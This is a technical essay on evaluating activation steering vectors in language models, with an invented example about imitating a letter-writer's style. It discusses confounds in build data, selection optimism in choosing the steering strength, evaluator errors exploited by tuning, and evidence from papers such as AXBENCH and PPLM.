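An experimenter also can't rule out $b$ by checking that vectors from separate groups of letters agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of wording the prompts used to build vectors. In some versions, every prompt on one side began with an instruction to show the behaviour, and every prompt on the other side began with an instruction to avoid it. With instructions and no answer filled in, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most datasets, but they steered no better overall than vectors built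 the other ways. Across the seven wordings, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with one another. The repeated instruction is therefore probably a large part of why vectors built with the same wording agreed so closely after only ten pairs.

### What happened outside the building data

Experiments on multiple-choice questions give the best evidence that held-out examples from the same source can hide such problems. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B using 40 datasets, most of them made of questions a language model had written about a behaviour or opinion. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the settings and 50% to test. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose per unit of strength.

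In several datasets, almost half of the test questions moved in the wrong direction. Some of this variation came from the dependence on answer labels mentioned earlier. Steering toward accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the target answer was B, while steering toward self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was A. Because the labels in the build set were balanced, a simple shared feature of the kind described above cannot explain this pattern. The test questions were balanced too, so an average over them would have hidden the pattern, which appeared only when the results were reported separately for each label.

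They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions mostly remained so with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were smaller on average. Held-out scores from the same source therefore helped predict results in other settings, but not well enough to replace testing in those settings.

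Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, changed the test format for mean-difference vectors that other researchers had built from multiple-choice questions for Llama 2 7B. One vector was meant to make the model corrigible, or willing to accept changes to itself. The steered model agreed to authorise a more formal tone when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options. When the same question had no options, the model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

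They then measured how steering changed the normalised log-likelihood of continuations to open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 had written one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. On the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model was least favourable to the behaviour, the corrigibility vector lowered the log-likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.04, but also lowered that of the desired ones by 0.01. A vector for short-sighted choices lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 and the desired ones by 0.02. A vector against hallucination had the intended effect, raising the desired continuations by 0.03 and lowering the opposing ones by 0.04. The tests covered one model, and GPT-4's prose may have been unnatural for it, so the results show that success in one format does not always carry over to another, but not how often it fails to.

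Later work has found the same weakness with newer models. Hao and colleagues tested steering vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B on held-out questions from the datasets used to build them, and the vectors worked at moderate strengths. They then wrote 540 new questions on nine behaviours, half offering a choice and half open-ended, to resemble what users might ask. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and they multiplied the two ratings. Steering made no obvious difference to this score on the new questions, apart from a possible faint signal at low strengths. The measure changed along with the questions, so the weaker result may not be due to the questions alone. A vector that strengthened the behaviour but made the answers less coherent could have left the combined score unchanged.

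*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) separates the concept from the format more directly by building vectors for the idea of an antonym from prompts in English, in French and in multiple-choice form. Vectors of an established type gave the largest gains when the test format matched the examples, but they could encode the format, such as French or multiple choice, along with the concept. Vectors from parts of the model that respond similarly across formats gave smaller gains but transferred better between formats. An experimenter who compared the two types only on held-out examples in the original format would therefore have preferred the type that also encoded the format.

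A contrastive vector can also pick up a preference for a label. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), this happens when a model's mistakes in a two-way classification task fall mostly in one class. The paper tests for this by applying the vector to a different rule, where a label preference alone should not help.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) refine the claim by Tan and colleagues that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, they report that steerability correlates strongly with simple measures of how well the two sides of the data separate, even after controlling for the layer and the dataset. In a synthetic experiment where they knew the true direction, better separation also went with a more accurate vector. Good separation is a useful sign,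 but it doesn't rule out that the vector captures a feature like the editor's semicolons, which would separate the letters from the archive texts very well.

All this evidence is indirect for author style. A style vector may have to transfer from letters to essays, or from one decade of a writer's life to another, and none of these experiments measured that. It does not have to transfer from multiple choice to open-ended text, because it is extracted from prose and used to generate prose.

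### Different vectors with the same score

Even when a held-out score contains no accidental feature, different vectors may score about the same. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed two vectors for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, using 50 contrastive pairs per trait. One vector was the mean difference, and the other was the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifier scores for their outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

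They explain this by approximating a vector's effect on the model's word scores, for small changes, as $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then adding any amount of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion than identical behaviour. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to the formality vector in Qwen2.5-3B, the word scores moved by 40.9, almost as much as with the original vector (43.7). The text could therefore have changed a good deal in ways the classifiers did not detect. In a test on several kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness also reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisier classifiers.

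For someone steering toward letters, the classifiers' insensitivity matters more than the mathematics. Suppose one vector adds semicolons and a better one does not. The two can tie on held-out exemplars if the evaluator doesn't detect semicolons. If it does, the vector that adds them wins, so the held-out score doesn't favour the better vector in either case.

### Matched comparisons and a different source

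One way to remove $b$ is to put it on both sides of the contrast, so that it cancels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can encode topic, writing style or length if the dataset does not balance them, and that hidden imbalances can remain even after balancing. Matching on subject is the usual first step. For the letters, the experimenter should also look for other people's letters in editions by the same editor, so that the semicolons appear on both sides and drop out of the vector.

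Such texts are hard to find, and a rewrite generated to differ from the exemplar in only one aspect may differ in others too. To check their single-aspect rewrites, Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how much each aspect of style had changed in 200 rewrites per aspect. Vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change vocabulary, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure.

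Matching can also remove too much. If the writer's sister wrote the comparison letters, they will share the family's jokes and turns of phrase, and some of these may be part of the manner the experimenter wants.

The other remedy is to take the final references from a different source, such as the writer's diary or unedited manuscripts. In the linear example, suppose the new references have their own accidental feature, the same size as $b$ but unrelated to it. With 1,500 texts on each side, the held-out score falls from 0.97 to 0.49, correctly reflecting that the vector's cosine with the true direction is only 0.70.

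A fall in score may mean that the vector carries the editor's punctuation, or that the writer wrote her diary in a different style from her letters. Scoring her genuine letters against the diary helps to distinguish the two. If they also score poorly, much of the fall probably comes from the change of genre. Manuscript letters would be better for this comparison than the printed ones, which also contain the editor's semicolons.

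A score that holds up on the diary is stronger evidence than any split of the edition could give, because the semicolons can't explain it. But testing on the diary only helps with problems that the two sources don't share. If her family destroyed everything she wrote in anger, the letters and the diary are both too mild, and no way of splitting the surviving text will reveal that.

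## Choosing the steering strength without inflating the score

Even when the exemplar letters are split cleanly between the vector and the judge, the experimenter still has to choose a steering strength. Keeping the one that scores best introduces selection optimism.

### The size of the bias

Suppose $k$ strengths are equally good, each with a true average score of $\mu$. The experimenter scores one response to each of $m$ prompts at each strength, and individual scores vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. They vary because some prompts are easier than others, the model samples its words at random, and the judge may rate the same text differently on a second reading. An average over $m$ prompts has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{m}$. If the $k$ averages are independent and roughly normal, the highest exceeds the truth by about

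$$c_k \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.70 for 14.

A judge that scores from 0 to 2 and often gives middling scores might have $s = 0.6$. With 14 strengths and 5 prompts, the selection optimism is then $1.70 \times 0.6/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.46, nearly a quarter of the scale. With 20 prompts it is about 0.23.

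These figures assume different prompts at each strength. Experimenters normally use the same prompts throughout, which helps. If the prompts happen to be easy, all the averages rise together and no strength gains an advantage. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores that two strengths receive on the same prompt. Only a share $1-r$ of the variance can then affect which strength wins, and the bias becomes

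$$c_k \, s \, \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{m}}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, it falls to 0.32 for 5 prompts and 0.16 for 20.

Choosing the highest-scoring strength inflates the score most when all the strengths are equally good. Clearly bad strengths seldom score highest, so including them adds little inflation. Neighbouring strengths also tend to produce similar texts, which reduces the inflation further.

Asking the judge to rate each text several times reduces only the noise that comes from the judge. If that noise is a third of the variance, three ratings per text lower the 0.46 to about 0.40. Using three times as many prompts would lower it to 0.26, but the model would have to generate three times as much text.

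With few prompts, the experimenter is also more likely to choose a worse strength. Suppose one strength is truly 0.2 better than another, with $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$. The worse one scores higher about 23% of the time on 5 prompts and 7% on 20. Scoring on new prompts removes the upward bias, but the experimenter may still have chosen the worse strength, so the score can understate what the vector would achieve at its best strength.

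### Many targets and many settings

Averaging over many targets does not remove the bias if the strength is chosen separately for each target. Each target's score is too high by the same expected amount, so the average is too. For example, suppose a test uses 500 targets with 5 prompts each, and the bias is 0.32 per target. If the reported scores vary between targets with a standard deviation of 0.4, their average looks reliable because its standard error is only 0.018, but it is still 0.32 too high.

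Choosing a single strength for all 500 targets would use 2,500 responses per strength and reduce the bias to about 0.014. A single strength works less well if the targets need different ones, and it requires the vectors to be on a comparable scale.

Experimenters rarely choose only the strength by score. They may also try several layers, several token positions at which to read or add the vector, and several methods of computing it. The number of candidates is the product of the number of options for each setting. The table uses $s = 0.6$ and treats every combination as equally good.

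| Settings tried | Candidates | $c_k$ | Bias, 5 prompts, $r = 0$ | Bias, 5 prompts, $r = 0.5$ | Bias, 20 prompts, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 strengths | 14 | 1.70 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| The same at 3 layers and 2 token positions | 84 | 2.45 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| The same with 4 methods | 336 | 2.91 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 14 candidates to 336 multiplies the work by 24 but the bias by only 1.7, so most of the bias at 336 is already present with a dozen.

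This is an old problem in machine learning. Cawley and Talbot (2010) found in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that over-fitting during model selection often has effects as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared.

### Choosing on half the prompts and scoring on the rest

Wu and colleagues split the prompts to avoid inflating the score when they choose a steering factor. Their AXBENCH benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). For each concept, they draw 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user requests, and generate a response of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 steering factors, which gives 140 responses per concept for every steering method.

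The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues pick the factor with the best overall score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

The split matters when comparing steering with prompting, because prompting has no steering factor and so can't benefit from a lucky choice of one. On the five scoring instructions, prompting averaged 0.894 and mean-difference steering averaged 0.239. Suppose a fifth of the mean-difference responses scored 1.2 and the rest scored zero. The average would be 0.24 and the standard deviation 0.48, and with $r = 0.5$ the formula gives a bias of about 0.26. The normal approximation is poor for scores like these, but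 reporting results from the half used to choose the factor could plausibly have doubled the steering score without changing the prompting score.

Five scoring responses per concept are enough when the scores are averaged over 500 concepts. With $s = 0.6$, the score for one concept has a standard error of 0.27, which is too large to judge a single vector. For the average over all 500, the standard error from sampling responses is about 0.012. The experimenter with one letter-writer has no other targets to average over and needs many more prompts.

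Splitting the instructions does not remove any systematic error in the judge's ratings, because the same judge scores both halves. The same model also wrote the examples of each concept. Its ratings are partly random because it runs at a sampling temperature of 1.0, but scoring on the fresh half keeps this randomness from inflating the result.

AXBENCH also tests whether a direction can detect its concept in labelled texts. Wu and colleagues multiply each steering factor by the largest activation found for that concept in this detection evaluation set. This puts the factors on a comparable scale, but the evaluation texts then also help set the steering strength.

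The harm is probably small, because the steering scores come from separate instructions. There is also a partial check from one method, which steers with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many separate directions. Wu and colleagues took these features' largest activations from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. When they used the detection set instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

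They also tuned the training settings of several methods on ten concepts that overlap with the 500. The overlap can hardly have changed the averages, because those ten are at most 2% of the concepts tested at a site, and for most of the steering methods they chose the settings by detection accuracy instead of steering scores.

### More prompts and repeated cross-validation

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the prompts more efficiently in *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AXBENCH which argues that sparse autoencoders steer much better than the benchmark suggested. They draw 20 instructions for each feature and try 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. They divide the instructions into four groups of five, choose the strength on three groups and score it on the fourth. Each group takes a turn as the scoring group, and they repeat the process ten times with different divisions.

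In the earlier example, choosing the strength on 15 instructions lowers the chance of picking the worse one from 23% to about 10%. Every instruction also contributes to the final score. The ten repeats average out the luck of how the instructions were divided, but they add no new instructions, so the score still depends partly on which 20 were used.

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AXBENCH applied one strength to all features, and present their own choice of a strength for each feature as a correction. Their description of AXBENCH appears to be mistaken, since Wu and colleagues state in that paper that they choose the strength independently for every concept. The two protocols differ mainly in how many instructions they use and how often they rotate them.

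Better tuning probably doesn't explain the improved scores. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with those in AXBENCH. Scores improved when they selected and labelled features with their own pipeline, which matches features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts.

Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted that pipeline's most sensitive settings by hand over a few rounds to get higher concept ratings from the judge, using one layer and seven of the 11 Stack Exchange forums. Cross-validating the strength does not correct optimism from this earlier tuning, because the judge's ratings had already influenced which features reached the test. The most trustworthy results are from the four forums and second layer that Jørgensen and Hansen kept out of the tuning.

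### A sycophancy study with separate tuning questions

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) is a useful case because its score doesn't depend on a judge. It tests whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic or Judge can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as effectively as a vector built for that purpose. This targeted vector is a mean difference from about 2,000 question pairs. In each of the 300 test questions, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer, so a negative change means less sycophancy.

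The researchers put half the questions in a tuning set and half in a test set. Each question appears twice, once with the answers in each order, and both versions stay in the same half. If they had separated the versions, tuning on one would have leaked information about the other.

Each model has eight nonzero steering strengths, four positive and four negative. On each of five tuning seeds, the researchers pick the strength at which the vector's score differs most, in the expected direction, from the average score of ten random vectors at the same strength. They then fix the strength they picked most often and test it on three seeds.

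Tuning and test questions are disjoint within each seed, but not across seeds. According to the paper, 19, 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions (12 to 15%) also occur in another seed's tuning set, and nobody has quantified the effect of this overlap.

A rough calculation suggests that the bias from this overlap is small. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 2 across questions, and all eight strengths are equally good. Reusing all 150 tuning questions would give a bias of about 0.23. If 15% of the test questions are reused, the bias is about 15% of that, or 0.03. The main effects are between 0.5 and 2.3, so the overlap could not have produced them.

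The comparison with random vectors is more of a problem:

| Change in sycophancy score | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge | −0.52 to −0.71 | −1.70 to −2.27 |
| Random vectors at the same strength, mean (standard deviation) | −0.15 (0.15) | −0.76 (0.91) |
| Targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Random vectors at the targeted vector's strength | −0.22 (0.16) | −1.10 (0.83) |

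On Gemma, the three roles are 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, so their directions clearly matter. On Qwen they are only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it, and a random push of the same strength as the targeted vector produced, on average, more than half of that vector's effect. The paper acknowledges that part of the effect on Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Testing on held-out questions cannot detect this, because the disturbance also lowers the score on new questions.

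The selection rule may also make the gap look a little too wide. It picks a strength for its large gap from the average of ten random vectors, and the test uses the same ten for comparison. On Qwen, the random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.91, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.29. If those ten happened to have unusually little effect at one strength, the rule would favour that strength. Using a fresh set of random vectors in the test would correct this, but new questions alone would not.

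The rule also doesn't check whether the model still produces sensible text. For the Pacifist role on Qwen, the rule selected a strength of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". The researchers flagged this condition as degraded and left it out of their main results.

The researchers tested 11 real conditions on each model but focused on seven. In their headline result, three critical roles achieve 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma. Two of the dropped roles, Scientist and Contrarian, are also critical roles, and including them lowers that figure to 59%. The researchers explain that they dropped these two because, on Qwen, both worked only when steered in the opposite direction. They also publish the scores for both roles, so readers can calculate the 59% themselves, and they caution against reading the exclusions as eliminating selection effects. Almost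 all the test questions were new, but the researchers chose which roles to feature after seeing how the roles did on them.

### Checking a strength chosen on the reported data

In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned the steering strength and scored it on the same data, then checked how much this mattered. They steered models that read images to make answers depend less on the perceived race or gender of the person pictured. For each method and model, they tried five strengths and chose the one with the lowest average bias on the same tests they reported.

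They point out that the absolute reductions may be optimistic, but say that no method has an advantage because all get the same treatment. Equal treatment doesn't guarantee this, because trying the same number of strengths for each method doesn't make their scores equally optimistic. A method whose scores vary a lot from one strength to the next can benefit more from a lucky result than one whose scores are steady.

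As a check, the researchers divided the pictured people into two groups, chose the strength on one group and measured bias on the other, then swapped the groups. Doing this for four models gave eight folds. The chosen strength matched the original one in six of them, and steering reduced bias in all eight held-out groups. Steering therefore still reduced bias when the strength was chosen on different people from those used to measure it.

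The ranking is less secure. In the main results, their method has the lowest average bias on all four models, but in the cross-fitted check it only "stays near the top on every model". Some of the original leads were narrow, with reductions of 80% against 78% on one model and 90% against 86% on another. Selection optimism could easily account for differences of that size.

The check also re-chose only the strength. The method has two other settings, which control how selectively it steers different parts of the image. Sun and colleagues tried 12 combinations of these on one model and one of the reported tests, at a fixed strength. The combination they use throughout had the lowest bias, 2.4, compared with 14.6 for the unsteered model. The second-best had 4.1, and the four combinations adjacent to the best one had between 4.5 and 11.0. All 12 beat the unsteered model, so the benefit doesn't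 depend on this choice. But the best combination's result looks partly lucky, because its neighbours all had about twice as much bias or more, and its 84% reduction is probably too high. A typical combination reduced bias by about 68%.

They measure general ability at the same steering strength they chose for reducing bias, a practice worth copying. A method's bias score then cannot come from a high strength and its ability score from a low one. They found that a rival method that did well on bias lost 6.1 percentage points on a general test with one model.

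### A procedure for the letters

In the lazy procedure, with its 14 strengths and 40 prompts, selection optimism adds about 0.11 to the score if $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$. The following procedure removes it:

1. Before generating anything, list the strengths, layers and other settings to try. Divide the 40 prompts into 20 for tuning and 20 for scoring. Keep near-duplicates together, such as declining a dinner invitation and declining a wedding invitation.
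2. Discard strengths that break the text, using measures that ignore style, such as repetition.
3. Generate answers to the tuning prompts and have the judge score them against the tuning letters. Choose every setting from these scores, including the layer.
4. Prefer a strength whose neighbours also do well. Averaging each score with those of the neighbouring strengths before choosing is a simple way to do this.
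5. Fix all the settings. Generate answers to the scoring prompts once, and have the judge score them against the final reference letters. Report fluency and any other measures at the same strength, along with the number of settings tried.

The final score has a standard error of about 0.13 because it rests on only 20 prompts. Cross-fitting lowers the standard error to roughly 0.09. The prompts are split into four groups of ten, and each group in turn is used for scoring while the other three are used to choose the strength. If the rotations choose very different strengths, the prompts don't distinguish between those strengths, and the experimenter might as well use the weakest.

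An experimenter can also avoid the problem by choosing the strength without measuring style, as Tran and colleagues do, but that strength may not be the best one for the writer.

An experimenter who compares methods and wants to report a score for the winner needs a third set of prompts. Suppose four methods each have their strength tuned on one set and are then compared on 20 new prompts. Each method's score is unbiased by itself, but the highest of the four scores is too high by up to about 0.10 with the same $s$ and $r$. The experimenter should rerun the winning method on prompts that were used neither to tune the strengths nor to pick the winner. Two sets are enough if the experimenter only wants to publish all four scores side by side.

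### When the scoring prompts have already been used

In practice, people look at the final score, dislike it, change something and try again. Once a score has influenced a decision, the scoring prompts have become tuning prompts. Recalculating the score does no harm if nothing changes as a result.

The best remedy is to write new prompts. This takes little effort for the letters, since anyone can think of 20 more occasions for writing one. The new prompts should cover the same kinds of occasion as the old ones, or a change in difficulty will be mistaken for inflation in the original score. The experimenter then freezes the settings, scores the new prompts once and reports that score, even if it is lower than the original.

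If no new prompts are available, the experimenter should report how many versions were scored and estimate the possible bias. With three versions and 20 prompts, the best version's score is too high by up to about 0.11 if the versions' scores are independent, or 0.08 if they correlate at $r = 0.5$. This estimate works only if the three versions were planned in advance, because someone who reads the worst responses and redesigns the vector to fix them can fit those 20 prompts much more closely than the estimate allows for.

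Another option is to repeat the entire selection within cross-validation, as Sun and colleagues did for the strength. The repeated selection must include every choice that used the scores. If a person made some of those choices by reading the outputs, a program can't rerun them, and the resulting score will still be somewhat inflated.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for consulting the same held-out data many times. It compares the score on the tuning data with the score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the tuning score. If they disagree, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added. Each query therefore reveals little about the held-out data, so the analyst can make many queries before the protection runs out. But the method needs a lot of data. With 20 prompts, the score already has a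 standard error of 0.13, and further noise would hide most of the differences the experimenter cares about.

The final reference letters are much harder to replace than the prompts because the letter-writer will not write any more. It is therefore sensible to use the tuning letters for all experiments until every setting is fixed, and only then show the judge the final letters.

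## When tuning finds the evaluator's mistakes

If the judge overrates a certain kind of writing, tuning may select the steering strength that produces the most of it. Testing that strength on new prompts corrects the bias from picking the highest score, but the score will still be inflated because the judge will overrate the new outputs too.

### Truth, systematic error and noise

The judge's average score at a steering strength $\lambda$ has three parts:

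$$S(\lambda) = T(\lambda) + E(\lambda) + N$$

$T$ is how close the output really is to the target. For the letters, it could be the average rating from readers who knew all of her writing well. $E$ is the systematic error, the amount by which the judge's average would still differ from $T$ after unlimited prompts and repeated ratings. $N$ is the random noise that causes selection optimism. New prompts give a new $N$, and using more of them shrinks it, but $T$ and $E$ stay the same. New sample letters don't remove $E$ either if the judge overrates long sentences regardless of which letters it is given.

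In this invented example, an experimenter tries five steering strengths, numbered from weakest to strongest. The scores run from 0 to 1 and have no noise.

| Strength | True closeness | Judge's error | Judge's score | Score from an evaluator with half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
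| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Strength 4 gets the judge's highest score, 0.75, but its true closeness is 0.50, which is worse than at strength 2 or 3. The judge gives 0.75 again on new prompts. A second evaluator without the error would give 0.50. One that shares half of the error would give about 0.63, which the experimenter might mistake for the corrected figure. Tuning with that evaluator would have led the experimenter to strength 3, so an evaluator can be good enough to choose a setting and still overstate the result.

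When the evaluator favors the wrong strength, using more tuning prompts makes tuning more likely to choose it. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the scores of two strengths on the same prompt correlate at 0.5. With 20 prompts, noise puts strength 3, the better choice, ahead of strength 4 about a third of the time. With 500 prompts, this happens about 1% of the time. The extra prompts nearly eliminate selection optimism, but they also leave little chance of choosing the better strength by luck.

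An error that is the same at every strength does not affect the choice. The judge prefers strength $j$ to the truly best strength $b$ only if $T_j + E_j \geq T_b + E_b$, which rearranges to

$$T_b - T_j \leq E_j - E_b.$$

Choosing the wrong strength therefore cannot lose more closeness than the difference between the two errors. In the example, the loss is 0.10 and the difference is 0.13. If the judge's error barely changes over the range of strengths, the sweep can lose only a little closeness, no matter how many strengths the experimenter tries.

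### Errors that change with the strength

A sweep over steering strengths can easily select exaggerated text that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. At a strength of 1, the mean-difference vector moves the average comparison activation onto the average exemplar activation. At a strength of 3, it moves the activation three times as far, well past the average for the letters. The score from the linear evaluator in the earlier algebra rises in proportion to the strength, so it keeps rising even after the text has gone too far. A judge that reads the text can make the same mistake. If the letter-writer puts a dash in every third sentence and the steered model puts three in every sentence, the imitation has become worse, but a judge that counts each dash as evidence of her style will give it a higher score.

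At still higher strengths, the text may consist of little but such markers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that in a standard transformer, as the strength grows, the model's word scores stop depending on the prompt and depend only on the vector. In its experiments on 11 models, a few words came to dominate, usually ones tied to the concept. At a strength of 200, steering toward joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A string of such words can score full marks if the judge checks only whether the concept is present. The judge in those experiments did this, and was told to accept any linked word, even if the sentence made no sense. The judge in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) is similarly told to ignore grammar, coherence and fluency, though it is one of several measures in a suite.

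*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, steered to accept changes to itself. At a steering strength of 10, the response degenerated and scored 0 out of 2 for fluency, yet the judge rated its behaviour +3 on a scale from −5 to +5. The experiment therefore filters out responses that are not fluent. In this case the error would not have changed which strength was chosen, because the fluent response at a strength of 2 scored +5.

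The effect on tuning is clearer in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which steers toward ten concepts with a method called HARP and tries seven strengths for each. Average relevance was 0.78 out of 2 when the researchers picked the best strength for each concept by relevance alone, but 0.20 when they picked by the harmonic mean of relevance, fluency and instruction-following. The judge may well have been right that the broken text contained the concept. Whether that counts as an error depends on the claim being made. For example, a heap of the letter-writer's favourite words contains her vocabulary but is not a good imitation of her writing.

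AXBENCH also uses the harmonic mean, which is a sensible safeguard against broken text. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* combines its concept and coherence ratings with an arithmetic mean, which is more forgiving. A response with full marks for the concept and none for coherence gets 50 out of 100, the same as a coherent response that lacks the concept. Neither formula helps if the text is fluent and the judge is wrong about the concept.

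*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found an error of this second sort at low strengths. As the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B more strongly toward "evil", the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped, and rose again. The first rise came from outputs with loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge, Gemma 3 12B, had wrongly labelled as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of related ideas that should not count, such as grief, regret and winter, the false peak shrank substantially.

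The paper suggests first finding the highest strength at which the text has not yet degenerated, then choosing the strength below it where the concept is most present and the loss of quality stays within a limit. This would exclude most strings of repeated markers, but it could still lead an experimenter to the false peak, where the text was merely sad.

The judge could be corrected because everybody knows that sadness is not evil. When the target is a letter-writer's style and nobody can describe it, the experimenter can't list near misses for the judge. The closest substitute is probably to show the judge letters by similar writers of her time, labelled as not hers.

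A simple rule can replace the judge for a few targets, though not for a writer's manner, which has no numeral or similar marker to check for. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports each vector's highest score across steering strengths, as rated by one language-model judge. For vectors that represent numeric temperatures, it also checks whether the target numeral appears in the text. Overly high scores from the judge can't affect that check, but a model that repeats the numeral would still pass.

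### Classifier-guided text and images

Before activation steering became common, researchers often used a classifier to control generated text, then scored the text with the same classifier, other classifiers, or both. Their systems are small by current standards, but their results let us compare a score the system optimised with scores it did not optimise.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes one such system, PPLM, which is closely related to steering. As GPT-2 generates text, PPLM uses a small classifier to repeatedly adjust the model's activations, for example toward positive sentiment. The system in *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) instead starts from a prompt followed by blanks, proposes one word at a time, and tends to accept words that improve a combined score for fluency and sentiment. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews provides the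 sentiment part of the score.

They generated 560 texts and measured how often two classifiers recognised the intended sentiment. One had guided their system. The other was a public classifier, also trained on Yelp reviews, that they had reserved for evaluation. They scored PPLM's texts with the same two classifiers, neither of which had guided PPLM.

| Length in tokens | Guided text, guiding classifier | Guided text, outside classifier | PPLM text, the same guiding classifier | PPLM text, outside classifier |
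|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

The guided text scores 25 to 30 points lower under the outside classifier than under the guiding one. PPLM's texts also lose 13 to 17 points, even though PPLM optimised against neither classifier, so the guiding classifier seems to score generated text higher in general. The remaining 12 to 16 points of the guided text's drop are a rough estimate of what the system gained by exploiting its own classifier. The system beats PPLM under both classifiers, but its lead is 2.6 to 3.2 times as large under the guiding one.

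In another task, Mireshghallah and colleagues rewrote sentences so that the people in them acted more decisively, for example by replacing "needed" with "got". They tried two guides, a trained classifier and a list of verbs to count. Text guided by the classifier scored 96.5% with the classifier and 69.0% with the list. Text guided by the list scored 86.0% with the list and only 23.1% with the classifier. When they used both as guides, the text scored about 90% with each, but neither was then an outside check. They attribute their system's high score on the list to guidance "directly built on the metrics we care about". Caring about a metric is a reason to guide the text with it, but doing so makes the metric unreliable for the final comparison.

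An evaluator can share errors with the classifier that guided the text, even when the two are separate networks, because they were trained on similar data. In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) guided text toward positive sentiment with a classifier trained on either film reviews or Yelp reviews. Outside classifiers scored the 20-token outputs. The one trained on the same film reviews gave similar scores to text guided by the film-review classifier (84.6%) and the Yelp classifier (83.0%). The one trained on Yelp scored the Yelp-guided text about six points higher, at 83.6% against 77.5%. With 300 texts per version, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so this is modest evidence that evaluators give higher scores to text guided by a classifier trained on the same kind of data.

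Human readers disagreed with a classifier much more sharply in *Plug and Play Language Models*. The paper compared its method, PPLM, with other systems, including a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive text. An outside classifier trained on film reviews labelled 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's outputs as positive, and it scored PPLM about the same, at 78.8% for positive and negative targets combined. But when human annotators compared the two systems side by side, they judged that the fine-tuned model had the right sentiment in 13.3% of cases and PPLM in 84.4%. The side-by-side format may have widened the gap, but the classifier clearly failed to detect something that the annotators saw. The classifier was not used to train the fine-tuned model, which shows that keeping an evaluator out of the optimisation does not by itself make it accurate.

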